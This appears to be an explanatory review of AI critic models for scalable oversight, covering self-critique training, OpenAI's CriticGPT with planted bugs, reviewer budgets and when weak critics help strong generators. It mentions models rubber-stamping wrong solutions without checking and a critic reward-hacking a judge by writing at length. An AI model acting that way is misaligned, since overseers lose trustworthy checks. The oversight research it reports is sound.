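*Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) measures the effects of training and size together. Its method, SCRIT, addresses rubber-stamping, the paper's term for a model approving a wrong solution without really checking it. The model is shown a correct solution to a maths problem, then goes through another solution to the same problem step by step, identifies the first error and writes a corrected version. The same model then checks the correction, and about half of 665,000 critiques pass. The model is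 trained on 170,000 of those that pass, this time without seeing the correct solutions.

The table shows how often each critic's own correction was right and how well the critic located the first error. The latter is measured by F1, which combines accuracy on right and wrong solutions.

| Critic | Correct after critique | Error location (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, trained | 41.7% | 12.5 |
| 7B, trained | 51.2% | 29.9 |
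| 32B, untrained | 53.9% | 35.8 |
| 32B, trained | 56.5% | 41.5 |
| 72B, untrained | 53.0% | 37.8 |
| 72B, trained | 58.3% | 45.1 |

SCRIT training let the 32-billion-parameter critic outperform an untrained one more than twice its size, but it didn't let the 7-billion-parameter critic outperform a model ten times its size. In *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, a trained small critic did outperform a model ten times its size, with the generator rewriting the answer. A SCRIT critic has to write the revision itself, so it must solve the problem, which favours large models.

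### Teaching the generator to check itself

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, ask why a model that can correct its answer doesn't give the right one in the first place. They had models answer a question, review the answer and then answer again, with no outside information about whether the first answer was right. GPT-4's accuracy on a sample of 200 GSM8K problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. After two rounds, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.9% to 74.7% on GSM8K and from 75.8% to 41.8% on a test of common sense.

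Earlier studies had reported gains because they used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising. When Huang and colleagues did the same, GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K rose to 84.3%. The models' main weakness was judging whether an answer needed changing. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 was more likely to change a right answer to a wrong one than to correct a wrong one. Other instructions reduced the losses for GPT-4-Turbo, but none of those tested produced a gain.

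Some apparent gains from criticism came from poor initial instructions. In a published test that asked a model to write text under set constraints, self-correction raised the score from 44.0 to 67.0, but the feedback instructions described the task more fully than the original ones did. When Huang and colleagues put the fuller description in the original request, the model scored 81.8 on its first attempt, and self-correction then lowered the score to 75.1. A developer considering a critic should therefore try better instructions first.

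Two years later, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) reached a more optimistic conclusion in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*. They planted errors in models' reasoning and found that a range of openly available models, including some with no special training in long reasoning, often corrected the errors as they continued writing. The two results are compatible, because recovering from a planted error is a different task from judging a finished answer. Silver and colleagues suggest that training for reasoning strengthens an ability that models already have.

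If poor judgement is the obstacle, a developer can train the generator to judge. SCRIT's results with this approach are mixed. It raised the 72-billion-parameter model's success at correcting deliberately wrong solutions from 39.7% to 50.0%, but the score rose only from 61.7% to 62.9% on solutions the model had written before this training. Many of those solutions were already correct, which left less to fix, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference. If 40% were wrong, a ten-point gain on the wrong ones would have added about four points overall, rather than 1.2. Most of the gain also came from one of the eight benchmarks, a set of science and maths questions, and the score on two others fell.

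SCRIT also gets fewer training examples from hard problems. The model's critiques passed its own check 91.8% of the time on GSM8K but only 27.1% of the time on olympiad problems, where a generator most needs help.

SCRIT trains by imitation on a fixed set of critiques. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a similar method that also gets better feedback by first showing the model a reference solution. Plain imitation of that feedback, which gives the model no practice at continuing from its own mistakes, failed in the paper's experiments. Training worked when the model wrote its own feedback and was adjusted towards what it would have written with the solution in view.

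Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, provide stronger evidence that a main model can be trained to do the critic's job. They used reinforcement learning to train one copy of each model to solve maths problems, rewarding each correct answer, and another copy only to judge whether its own solutions were correct. The second copy was trained on equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, so it could not earn a high reward by always giving the same verdict.

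The first two columns of scores give average accuracy on six maths benchmarks. The others give accuracy at judging another model's solutions.

| Model size | Solving, after training to solve | Solving, after training to check | Checking, untrained | Checking, after training to solve | Checking, after training to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 20.2% | 21.7% | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3B | 28.5% | 29.5% | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
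| 7B | 38.9% | 38.4% | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Training a model only to check answers made it about as good at solving problems as training it to solve them, and its answers were shorter. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 1,152 tokens per answer, compared with 4,458 for the copy trained to solve, so users would pay for about a quarter as many tokens. A separate critic would have added to the cost of each answer. Chen and colleagues also report that combining the two kinds of training worked better than training only to solve.

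The study concludes that learning to solve problems does not teach a model to check solutions. The results for the two smaller models support this, but the largest of the three gained 4.4 points at checking from learning to solve, almost as much as from learning to check. The study tested only three sizes, none of them large, so it can't show whether bigger models learn to check solutions without separate training.

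At least one large model has already been trained with a version of this method. The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) describes a reinforcement-learning run in which the developers switch the model to judging its own attempts whenever its progress at solving problems stalls. They say this speeds up training and improves the model's answers. They also observe that even advanced reasoning models often can't tell whether their own work is correct.

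Critics can also improve the reward model used to train the generator. In *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) do this with a method called Critic-RM. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model writes ten critiques of each response, each with a score. The researchers keep the pairs of responses whose average scores agree with people's preferences, then have the model rank or summarise the critiques to get better ones. The reward model first learns to write such critiques and later to score a response with the help of its critique.

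On RewardBench, a test of choosing the better of two responses, Critic-RM scored 90.5%, compared with 86.4% for an ordinary reward model trained on the same preferences. The 405-billion-parameter Llama scored 84.1% without being trained as a judge, and a 340-billion-parameter reward model from another developer scored 92.0%. Critic-RM must write a critique before each score, but if a developer uses it only in training, those critiques add no expense when people use the finished generator. Yu and colleagues used Critic-RM to choose among sixteen answers but did not train a generator with it, so it is unknown how much of the benefit a generator would retain.

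### Errors that survive self-checking

Reasoning models, which write out long solutions before they answer, often seem to check their work. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined how often this changes the result in *First Try Matters*. They collected 3,427 solutions from each of eight reasoning models, with 7 to 685 billion parameters, and used another model to find every point where a solution reached a possible answer. They counted everything after the first possible answer as reflection.

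More than 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged, and generally fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflection used 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. The models reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) similarly finds that checks after an answer mostly repeat the earlier reasoning.

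Kang and colleagues then fine-tuned two smaller models on solutions with different amounts of reflection, keeping the total training tokens the same. Models trained on solutions that continued to the sixth possible answer were 4.05 points more accurate than models trained on solutions cut off at the first. Of that gain, 3.75 points came from better first answers and only 0.3 from later corrections.

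This result supports having the main model take over the critic's job, because training on text full of checking made the models better at getting the answer right the first time. But the models rarely changed a wrong answer once they had given it, and a separate critic might catch some of the mistakes that the main model keeps confirming.

In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a separate critic while keeping the generator frozen. They found that rewarding the critic only for successful revisions made it too cautious, so many wrong answers stayed wrong. Adding a reward for correcting wrong answers made it too aggressive, and more right answers became wrong after revision. They therefore trained the critic first to judge answers correctly, then to write comments that led to correct revisions, while still rewarding correct judgments.

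*Critique-RL*, a 2025 preprint, added a 7-billion-parameter critic to a reasoning model of the same size that already checks its own work. Accuracy rose from 84.6% to 86.6% on MATH-500, which contains maths problems like those in the critic's training, and from 21.6% to 30.4% on TheoremQA, which also covers physics, engineering and finance.

The larger gain, on TheoremQA, is harder to interpret because the critic's verdicts were right only 51.1% of the time. The generator answered 21.6% of the questions correctly, so a critic that rejected every answer would have been right 78.4% of the time. With such poor verdicts, some of the nearly nine-point gain may have come from the second attempt itself. The generator and the critic also both came from the Qwen family, so the result doesn't show that a critic must come from a different family to catch errors the generator missed.

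A main model may be able to catch its own repeated errors without a separate critic. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* tests this on 62 cases in which a reasoning model had failed to correct its first answer. The researchers cut off each solution after the wrong answer and prompted the model to find the cause of the error, consider alternatives and change its approach. The model then corrected some of the answers it had previously failed to correct.

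### Narrow critics and general models

Making a generator larger is a dependable way to improve it. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, going from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters raised average accuracy by 17 to 19 points across six maths benchmarks and improved the score on each one. This held whether they trained the model to solve or to check, a choice that changed the average by 1.5 points at most. These results alone don't show that size helps outside maths, but Davidson and colleagues offer broader support, noting that more pre-training tends to help with nearly everything.

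Tang and colleagues tested whether a critic's skill carries over to another subject. They trained SCRIT on maths and tested it on science questions, half with correct solutions and half with wrong ones. Its score across three science benchmarks rose from 52.8% to 61.4%, but most of the gain came from one benchmark, where the score rose from 42.1% to 64.7%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the score fell from 31.1% to 29.5%. A critic trained on science instead averaged 67.4% on the science benchmarks.

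*CritICL* (2026) tests a method that needs no trained critic. It collects critiques of typical mistakes by small models and places them in the main model's prompt as examples. The main model averaged 59.7 on two maths benchmarks with critiques from maths, 58.4 with critiques from GPQA, and 59.5 with a mixture. The paper suggests that mistakes such as skipped steps and missing constraints occur in every subject, while misapplied formulas need examples from the same subject.

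Critic-RM also transferred to new tests. On CrossEval, which covers English, reasoning, coding and tool use, its average accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 70.1% for the ordinary reward model. It gained one to two points on two other collections of human preferences. Its training data was already broad, covering conversation, reasoning, coding and safety. It also had 70 billion parameters, so these results are not evidence that a small critic can handle such a wide range of tasks.

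Critics keep some of their skill on tasks they weren't trained on, but the benefit there is smaller and less predictable. A company that serves many kinds of request would need a broad critic or several narrow ones, and falling model prices make it simpler to buy a better generator instead. A company that spends most of its budget on one task has less reason to pay for general improvement. Even OpenAI, which can retrain its own generators, uses a separate code reviewer.

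A company that can't retrain its generator can wait for the next version or choose a different model, but it can't teach the current one to check the company's kind of work. It can still train a separate critic, as Xie and colleagues did to improve GPT-4o's code. The training set doesn't have to be huge. Tang and colleagues used only 10,000 examples for their science critic, although each one required a problem with a known correct solution.

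## The case for critics as aids to human judgement

People who value critics for oversight want them to improve the decisions of whoever judges an answer. The decisions that matter most are often those developers use for training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, a reward model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the developer trains the main model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If people approve code with a hidden flaw, the training encourages more code like it.

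OpenAI said it built CriticGPT in 2024 because ChatGPT's mistakes were becoming subtler as the model improved, which made them harder for the people rating its answers to spot. Using a better generator doesn't remove this problem and may make it worse, since the errors that remain are the ones people tend to miss.

### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

Many of ChatGPT's answers contain no serious error, and when one does, the person comparing critiques may not know about it. That makes it hard to tell whether a critique has found the important problem. McAleese and colleagues got round this by paying contractors to plant bugs. The training had four steps:

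1. A contractor edits code written by ChatGPT to introduce a subtle bug, then describes the bug as if reporting it in a code review. The contractor also tries an existing critic on the altered code, and the bug should escape it at least once in three attempts.
2. The same contractor compares four critiques of the altered code, three by models and one made from the contractor's own description. Each gets marks from 1 to 7 for whether it mentions the planted bug, whether it misses other severe problems, whether it contains nitpicks or invented bugs, and how good it is overall.
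3. A reward model learns to predict the overall rankings.
4. The critic writes new critiques, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the critic towards the kind that scores well.

Critics trained without planted bugs did much worse, even at finding naturally occurring bugs. McAleese and colleagues suspect that contractors disagreed more about which critique was better when they had no known bug to look for, so the reward model was trained on noisier rankings.

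OpenAI added a search that runs each time someone uses the critic. A long list of complaints is more likely to include the real bug, but it is also more likely to include false ones, and the search lets the developer choose the balance. Every comment by CriticGPT starts with a quotation from the code. The search program makes the critic start a quotation, samples four continuations, and keeps the two that the reward model scores highest. It then extends each of those in four ways and repeats the process for four rounds in all. The first round produces four critiques and the other three produce eight each, which makes 28. The program returns the critique with the highest value of

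r + λh

where r is the reward model's score, h is the number of quoted passages, and λ is a weight that the developer sets. Suppose that a critique with two comments scores 1.0 and one with five comments scores 0.4. At λ = 0.1 the short critique wins by 1.2 to 0.9, and at λ = 0.3 the long one wins by 1.9 to 1.6. A developer who is more worried about missed bugs than false ones can therefore raise λ without retraining the critic. At OpenAI's usual setting, CriticGPT commented on four passages on average.

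### CriticGPT with and without a human reviewer

The human reviewers in the study came from the pool OpenAI used for training ChatGPT. They had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about fifty minutes on each review. Models still caught many more of the planted bugs than the reviewers did, and contractors preferred the models' critiques more than 80% of the time. McAleese and colleagues think this is mainly because people wrote fewer comments, and partly because some software libraries were unfamiliar and some bugs were hard.

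CriticGPT had trained mostly on planted bugs, so natural ones are a fairer test. OpenAI therefore also tested it on ChatGPT mistakes that an earlier rater had caught. Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of comparisons, and to ordinary ChatGPT's critiques also in 63%, counting a tie as half a win. The natural bugs were generally less severe than the planted ones and easier for people to find.

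Other reviewers started from CriticGPT's comments, which they kept or deleted more often than they edited them or added their own. Their reviews covered more of the serious problems than those of people working alone, and contained fewer invented bugs and nitpicks than CriticGPT's own critiques, but were no more comprehensive than those critiques. Contractors preferred the assisted reviews to unaided ones in 60% of comparisons, and preferred CriticGPT's own critiques to unaided reviews at least as often. The reviewers mostly helped by removing false complaints. CriticGPT can also make fewer false complaints by writing less, but it then misses more problems. Reviewers using CriticGPT achieved a better balance between finding problems and avoiding false complaints than it could alone at any setting.

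CriticGPT's review of the "/safedir" function shows why this filtering is useful. The review identified the faulty path test, but it also criticised the code for opening files only for reading and suggested that this might create vulnerabilities. A reviewer who knows what the function is for can delete that second comment, whereas a generator that follows every comment might give the function write access that nobody asked for.

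OpenAI also ran the critic, without the search, on answers in ChatGPT's training data that one person had rated "flawless". Most of these answers did not involve code. Whenever the critic reported a problem, another person reviewed the answer with the critique in view. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. When people rated "flawless" answers a second time without critiques, they lowered the rating substantially in only 6% of cases.

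The 24% refers only to answers that the critic had flagged, so it doesn't mean that the critic revealed four times as many bad answers. If it flagged a quarter of all the "flawless" answers, for example, 24% of those would be 6% of the total. The critic would still be useful, because people would need to reread only a quarter as many answers to find the same number of problems. Some reviewers may also have marked down a good answer because the critique was persuasive.

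An early critic's comments did not significantly improve contractors' judgements of hard competition code. The contractors saw two solutions, one of which worked, and had twenty minutes to choose between them without running either. The researchers had sampled the generator many times to get working solutions to such hard problems but had sampled only one critique of each solution, and they suspect this imbalance was the reason.

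### Two different claims of "30x"

McAleese and colleagues trained GPT-4-style models with different amounts of pre-training compute and measured how often each missed a planted bug. Ordinary ChatGPT models missed fewer bugs as pre-training compute increased. Extending this trend, they estimated that an ordinary ChatGPT model would need around 30 times as much pre-training compute to match CriticGPT run without its search. They call the extrapolation "naive", and it assumes no extra data for the larger model and no change to ChatGPT's usual training.

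The estimate applies to finding planted bugs, not to writing better code. On natural bugs, the version of CriticGPT without search was sometimes less comprehensive than ordinary ChatGPT, partly because ChatGPT had received more fine-tuning. An estimate based on that measure might therefore show no gain. CriticGPT covered the natural bugs better than a version of ChatGPT with a similar amount of training, and it made fewer false complaints.

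CriticGPT, which started from the same checkpoint as ChatGPT, was not small, and a smaller critic might do worse. The researchers also trained models of several sizes just to detect whether someone had planted a bug in code. Small models struggled, and accuracy rose steadily with size.

Cobbe and colleagues had made their own "30x" claim for a maths verifier three years earlier, and people can easily confuse the two.

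| | Maths verifier, 2021 | CriticGPT, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| What improved | Share of maths problems solved | Share of planted bugs caught |
| What it might replace | A larger generator | A larger critic |
| What "30x" multiplies | Parameters | Pre-training compute |
| Basis | Comparison with an actual 175B model | Extrapolation from smaller models |
| Size of the checker | Same as the generator, 6B | Same pre-trained model as ChatGPT |

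The verifier's figure is about the quality of the answers users receive, so it can help someone decide whether to buy a larger generator. CriticGPT's figure is useful to someone who already wants a code reviewer and is deciding whether to train a specialist or wait for a bigger general model. Neither figure comes from a critic much smaller than the model it checks.

### From better judgements to a better model

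The direct way to test whether a critic's help leads to a better model would be to train one generator on ratings from people with a critic and another on ratings from people without one, then compare the code they write. McAleese and colleagues considered this too expensive and instead assumed that if contractors catch more bugs, the resulting data will train a better model.

The researchers also explain why a critic's help with ratings might not improve the generator trained on them. A critic can offset some human biases while introducing new ones, and a consistent bias in the ratings could make the generator worse. If a critic regularly flags harmless code as faulty, for example, the generator may learn to avoid writing it. The researchers don't know what balance between missed bugs and false alarms would produce the best training data, because finding out would mean collecting ratings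 and training a generator separately at each setting. OpenAI announced in 2024 that it was starting to bring critics like this into its rating process, but the announcement does not show that the models trained on those ratings improved.

A later experiment tested how a critic affects the generator being trained, though with an AI judge instead of people. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model to solve maths problems, using a weaker Gemini model's verdicts on its solutions as the reward. In one version the judge read only the solution. In the other it also read a critique, and the critic received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution. The model being trained learned to act as both generator and critic.

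On problems held back from training, the generator's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it. Training with the correct answers instead of a judge gave 77.3%, so the critic recovered about 45% of the accuracy lost by relying on a weak judge. The judge's verdicts also stayed accurate for longer during training with the critic. The critic needed a strict word limit, because in early trials without one it won almost every time by writing at length. The experiment supports OpenAI's assumption that helping the judge can improve the model, but a person might react differently to the same critiques, and the critic was as large as the generator.

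Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, tested a simpler part of the assumption, that a model learns more from more accurate labels. They used a collection of patient notes from which a model has to calculate medical risk scores. GPT-4 had helped produce the original answers, and at least 27% of those in the test set were probably wrong or impossible to calculate. The researchers had five copies of a newer model work out each answer independently and generally kept an answer if four agreed on it. They then trained two copies of an 8-billion-parameter model, one on the old answers and one on the new.

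On 50 cases that physicians had worked out themselves, the model trained on the new answers was right 51.9% of the time, compared with 38.4% for the model trained on the old ones. The researchers had picked those cases from those where the old and new answers differed most, so the gap is larger than it would be on typical cases. On related medical tests, the advantage was about one percentage point. Better labels did produce a better model here, but AI systems made those labels without human help, and many of the old labels were badly wrong. A critic that helps competent reviewers catch a few more bugs would probably make less difference.

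### Quality per hour of human time

*Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* (Buck Shlegeris, 2024) argues that the number of actions an AI system takes is a more central problem than actions no human could understand, which much writing about scalable oversight imagines. In the situation it describes, people could understand any one action if they investigated for long enough, but they can't do that for all of them. For example, a coding agent may keep submitting changes to a program. The reviewer needs to know whether each change is good enough and whether it adds a vulnerability, but not the best way to write it.

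Shlegeris therefore wants to measure oversight by the quality of judgement that people can reach in a given amount of time. Any project has to set a budget for reviewing each action, and that budget determines how subtle a problem the reviewers can catch. He expects much of the risk from AI to come from early systems that are not much smarter than people. A project would probably understand a dangerous action by such a system if it spent its entire budget on that one action, but it could easily miss the danger with a normal budget.

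Suppose a company's coding agents submit 10,000 changes a month, of which 500 contain a serious bug. At fifty minutes per review, as in the CriticGPT study, reviewing every change would take about 8,300 hours, or 52 people working full time. If the company has only 1,000 hours for review, it can spend six minutes on every change or fifty minutes on 1,200 of them. A random 1,200 would include about 60 buggy changes. If reviewers spot the bug in half of these, they find 30, or about one for every 33 hours of review.

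Now suppose a critic reads all 10,000 changes first and flags 1,200, of which 300 contain a serious bug. Its recall, the share of buggy changes it flags, is 60%, and its false-alarm rate, the share of sound changes it flags, is about 9.5%. The reviewers spend the same 1,000 hours on the flagged changes. If they still spot only half the bugs in the changes they review, they find 150 instead of 30, with less than seven hours of review per bug found. If the critic's comments help them spot 80%, they find 240.

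In this example, three-quarters of the critic's flags are false alarms, yet the same hours of work uncover at least five times as many bugs. But nobody looks at the 200 buggy changes the critic missed. The company could keep part of its budget for reviewing a random sample of unflagged changes, which would also show how much the critic is missing.

Shlegeris distinguishes how many judgements a budget will buy from how long each one takes to arrive. If an agent has to wait fifty minutes for approval before each of ten risky steps, it loses more than eight hours, however many reviewers the company employs. Slow judgements also make it harder to train a model while it is still producing the actions being reviewed.

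A developer might not need so many judgements. Shlegeris suggests that large models may learn enough from each label to make a few expensive labels a better purchase than many cheap ones. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) examines this trade-off by fine-tuning models on language tasks with two possible answers. Many cheap labels worked better in some conditions, and fewer good ones in others. In some conditions, a mixture gave higher accuracy for less money than either kind alone. A critic that improves each review without speeding it up is most valuable where label quality matters more than quantity.

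### How reviewers respond to AI help

In the example above, the critic saves time by selecting what people should read, but it may not shorten the reading itself. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) planted 48 problems in twelve small programs and had 29 developers review the programs. The developers worked alone on some reviews and started from a GPT-4 review on others. For a third group of reviews, the researchers gave the developers comments that identified every planted problem and told them an AI tool had written the comments.

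| Starting point | Median time | Planted problems found |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 37 minutes | 50% (median) |
| Review by GPT-4 | 42 minutes | 50% (median) |
| Complete list of the planted problems | 50 minutes | Usually 100% |

The sample was small and the differences in time were not statistically significant, but there was no sign that either kind of help made reviewing faster, because the developers had to read each comment and check it against the code. GPT-4's reviews mentioned 42% of the planted problems on average, and developers who started from them found few others. The extra problems these developers reported were mostly minor. They tended to stay near the lines GPT-4 had commented on, while people working alone looked in more varied places. Tufano and colleagues recommend that reviewers look at the code themselves before they see the AI's comments.

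By Shlegeris's measure, the complete list was worth having even though it did not make reviews faster. The programs had an average of four planted problems each, so going by the medians, an unaided reviewer spent about 18 minutes per problem found, compared with about 12 for a reviewer with the complete list and 21 for one with GPT-4's review. A critic can therefore be worth using because it improves each review, provided it catches problems the reviewer would have missed.

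Results from everyday work are mixed too. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites an industrial study of 4,335 pull requests (proposed changes to a program). Developers acted on many of the automated comments, but some were wrong or irrelevant, and the average pull request took longer to close.

How people and an AI divide the work also affects accuracy. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested how well people and an AI fact-checker could judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. The AI was right about 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences, compared with 75.1% for the average person. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, a majority vote of human raters was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the AI. Using the human vote for those sentences and the AI's judgement for the rest raised overall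 accuracy to 89.3%.

The researchers then gave different groups of raters different parts of the AI's output. On the 280 difficult sentences, search results and quoted evidence raised the average rater's accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict were not significantly more accurate than raters working alone. They did better when the AI was right, but made more mistakes by following it when it was wrong. The combined system reached 91.3% accuracy when it used majority votes from raters who saw only the evidence.

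A critic's comment is closer to the reasoning and verdict than to the evidence. If the same pattern holds for code, a comment that includes an input on which the program fails should be safer than one that only claims there is a bug, because the reviewer can check it by running the program. CriticGPT's quotations show the reviewer where to look, but the reviewer still has to work out whether the complaint is true.

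The benefit of help may also fade as raters gain practice. Jain and colleagues repeated the test after their raters had become more practiced, and their unaided accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Showing them the evidence no longer improved their accuracy on the difficult sentences, and showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence lowered it. A company that buys a critic for its reviewers would have to keep comparing their work with and without it.

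## Whether a weaker model can check a stronger one

A small critic can help a much better generator only if it notices mistakes that the generator missed. Saunders and colleagues measured generator-discriminator-critique gaps, which compare abilities within a single model, so their results don't show whether a weaker model can check a stronger one. That depends on the task, how often the critic is wrong, and how good the generator already is.

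### Tasks that are easier to check than to do

Some answers are easy to check even when they are hard to find. Finding the prime factors of a large number can take a huge amount of computation, but multiplying the proposed factors to check their product is easy. A critic can also prove that a program has a bug by giving an input that makes it fail, without knowing how to write a better program.

A critic can also check a long solution one step at a time. A generator that gets each of eight steps right 90% of the time solves 43% of its problems. It would solve 99% if a perfect checker inspected each step as it appeared and the generator had up to three tries at each. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) proves a related result for checkers that learn from examples, assuming that the generator can always extend a correct beginning into a complete correct solution.

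Formal proofs are written in a language that a computer can check. *Odds Law* (2026) points out that a sound proof checker is reliable however the proof was produced. A simple program can therefore check proofs from even the strongest model. Learned checkers have no such guarantee, particularly once developers optimise a generator to pass their checks.

Tests give less assurance than proofs, and someone has to write them. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026) examines coding tasks where no reliable tests are available, so the model has to write its own. According to the paper, a model may lose this ability when developers shrink or compress it. Poor tests can give the same results for a correct program and a faulty one. Whether a small critic can check a much stronger generator may therefore depend on its access to good tests.

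### Missing knowledge, omissions and taste

Checking an answer is no easier than producing one when it depends on a fact the checker doesn't know. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) describes a system that flags wrong claims about chemicals and gives the model the correct value from a reference source. For molecular formulas, it caught 82% of the errors, and the model corrected 97% of those, which cut the error rate from 22% to about 4%. Flagging errors without supplying the correct value did not improve accuracy, because the model had never learned the formulas of obscure compounds and could only guess again. A small critic usually knows fewer facts than a large generator, but access to a reference source can make up for this.

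Omissions are difficult to catch for a different reason. The critic has no false sentence to quote, so it has to know what should have been there. A summary of a contract might be accurate in every line and leave out the deadline for cancelling. If the user supplies a list of points the summary must cover, a small model can probably check them off. Without the list, the model has to read the contract and decide what matters, which is most of the work of writing the summary.

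A perfect checker of correctness doesn't make judgements of taste easy. *Flood and Harvest* (2026) includes a theorem headed "Verification is not taste", about a program that tries to generate valuable mathematics. Once the program has identified which system of valid statements it is working in, a perfect test of validity doesn't help it learn the full range of valuable ones. A critic of essays or product designs faces a similar problem, because an essay can be free of errors and still be dull.

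### The net effect on accuracy

Even a critic that finds most errors can make a good generator worse, because the generator may also change correct answers in response to false complaints. Suppose that the generator revises only the answers that the critic flags. The change in accuracy is then

change = (1 − a) · r · f − a · s · b

where

- a is the generator's accuracy before revision,
- r is the critic's recall, the share of wrong answers it flags,
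- f is the share of those flagged errors that the generator fixes,
- s is the false-alarm rate, the share of correct answers that the critic flags,
- b is the share of those falsely flagged answers that the generator spoils.

The first term counts the wrong answers that become right, and the second counts the right answers that become wrong. Xie and colleagues' equation counts the same changes, but this one separates the critic's contribution (r and s) from the generator's response (f and b).

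Suppose a critic flags 80% of wrong answers (r = 0.8) and 20% of correct ones (s = 0.2). The generator then fixes 50% of the flagged wrong answers (f = 0.5) and spoils 20% of the flagged correct ones (b = 0.2). If the generator starts at 60% accuracy, 400 of every 1,000 answers are wrong. The critic flags 320 of them, and the generator fixes 160. The critic also flags 120 of the 600 correct answers, and the generator spoils 24. The net gain is 136 correct answers, or 13.6 percentage points.

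If the generator starts at 95% accuracy, only 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong. The critic flags 40 of them and the generator fixes 20. But the critic also flags 190 of the 950 correct answers, and the generator makes 38 of those wrong, so accuracy falls by 1.8 points.

| Accuracy before | Errors fixed | Correct answers spoiled | Net change | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 16.0 points | 2.4 points | +13.6 points | 73% |
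| 80% | 8.0 points | 3.2 points | +4.8 points | 50% |
| 91% | 3.6 points | 3.6 points | 0 | 28% |
| 95% | 2.0 points | 3.8 points | −1.8 points | 17% |

The critic is equally skilled in every row. It becomes harmful when the main model's accuracy is above about 91%, because there are fewer errors to find and more correct answers to flag by mistake. If a person reads the flags instead, the critic doesn't directly spoil any answers, but at 95% accuracy about five out of six flags are false.

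Rearranging the formula gives the condition for a critic to help:

r / s > [a / (1 − a)] · (b / f)

The critic's ratio of recall to false-alarm rate has to exceed only 0.6 when the generator is 60% accurate, but 7.6 when it is 95% accurate. The critic in the example has a ratio of 4. Perfect recall would raise that only to 5, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 20% to 10% would raise it to 8. For a very accurate generator, reducing false alarms is therefore more valuable than finding more errors.

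*Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) shows the harm with real models. Llama 3.2 and Mistral, two openly available models, each solved 500 arithmetic problems, then solved them again after seeing the other's worked solutions. Llama 3.2's accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4% after it saw Mistral's solutions. It corrected 32 of its 81 wrong answers but changed 114 of its 419 right answers to wrong ones. Mistral's accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2% with Llama's solutions, as it corrected 263 wrong answers and changed only 10 right ones to wrong.

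A worked solution may mislead more than a critique would, because it offers a complete alternative answer, but the experiment still shows how a weaker helper can do damage. Llama 3.2 fixed about 40% of its wrong answers, but it had started with five times as many right ones, so losing a much smaller share of those was enough to outweigh the corrections.

Huang and colleagues' test of GPT-4 on school maths had even less room for improvement, since only nine of the model's 200 first answers were wrong. Reitich calculates that GPT-4 must have changed between 8 and 17 right answers to wrong ones when it first reviewed its work.

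Measured values of f can also be misleading. Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, studied models that revised their own answers and found that many apparent corrections only fixed the format, for example where the first response had run out of space or had put its answer where the marking program couldn't find it. In a small check on two very large models, revision raised accuracy by up to 27.5 points, but none of the net gain came from answers that the program could read both before and after revision. Anyone who estimates the formula from test results should first check that the program can read the original answers.

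### How recall and false alarms change

The worked example assumes that r and s stay the same as the generator improves. In practice, recall is likely to fall, because a better generator no longer makes the obvious mistakes. The false-alarm rate may fall a little on the same questions, since a better generator's correct answers tend to be clearer, but it is likely to rise if people start giving the generator harder questions.

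In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested these relationships with fifteen models, each serving as both generator and checker. Fourteen were open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and the other was GPT-4o. Each model made 64 attempts at each of 2,347 maths problems, 1,196 questions on academic subjects and 901 questions that required reasoning about ordinary language. Each checker then judged eight answers per question from each generator, half of them correct where possible. The checkers saw no reference answer and explained their reasoning before giving a verdict. The generators did not revise their answers, so the study measures r and s but not f or b.

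**Checkers rejected more correct answers as questions became harder**, while their recall showed no clear trend. The researchers rated difficulty by how often the fifteen models solved a question. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable checkers, reports that checkers rejected 49.0% of correct answers in the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% in the easiest.

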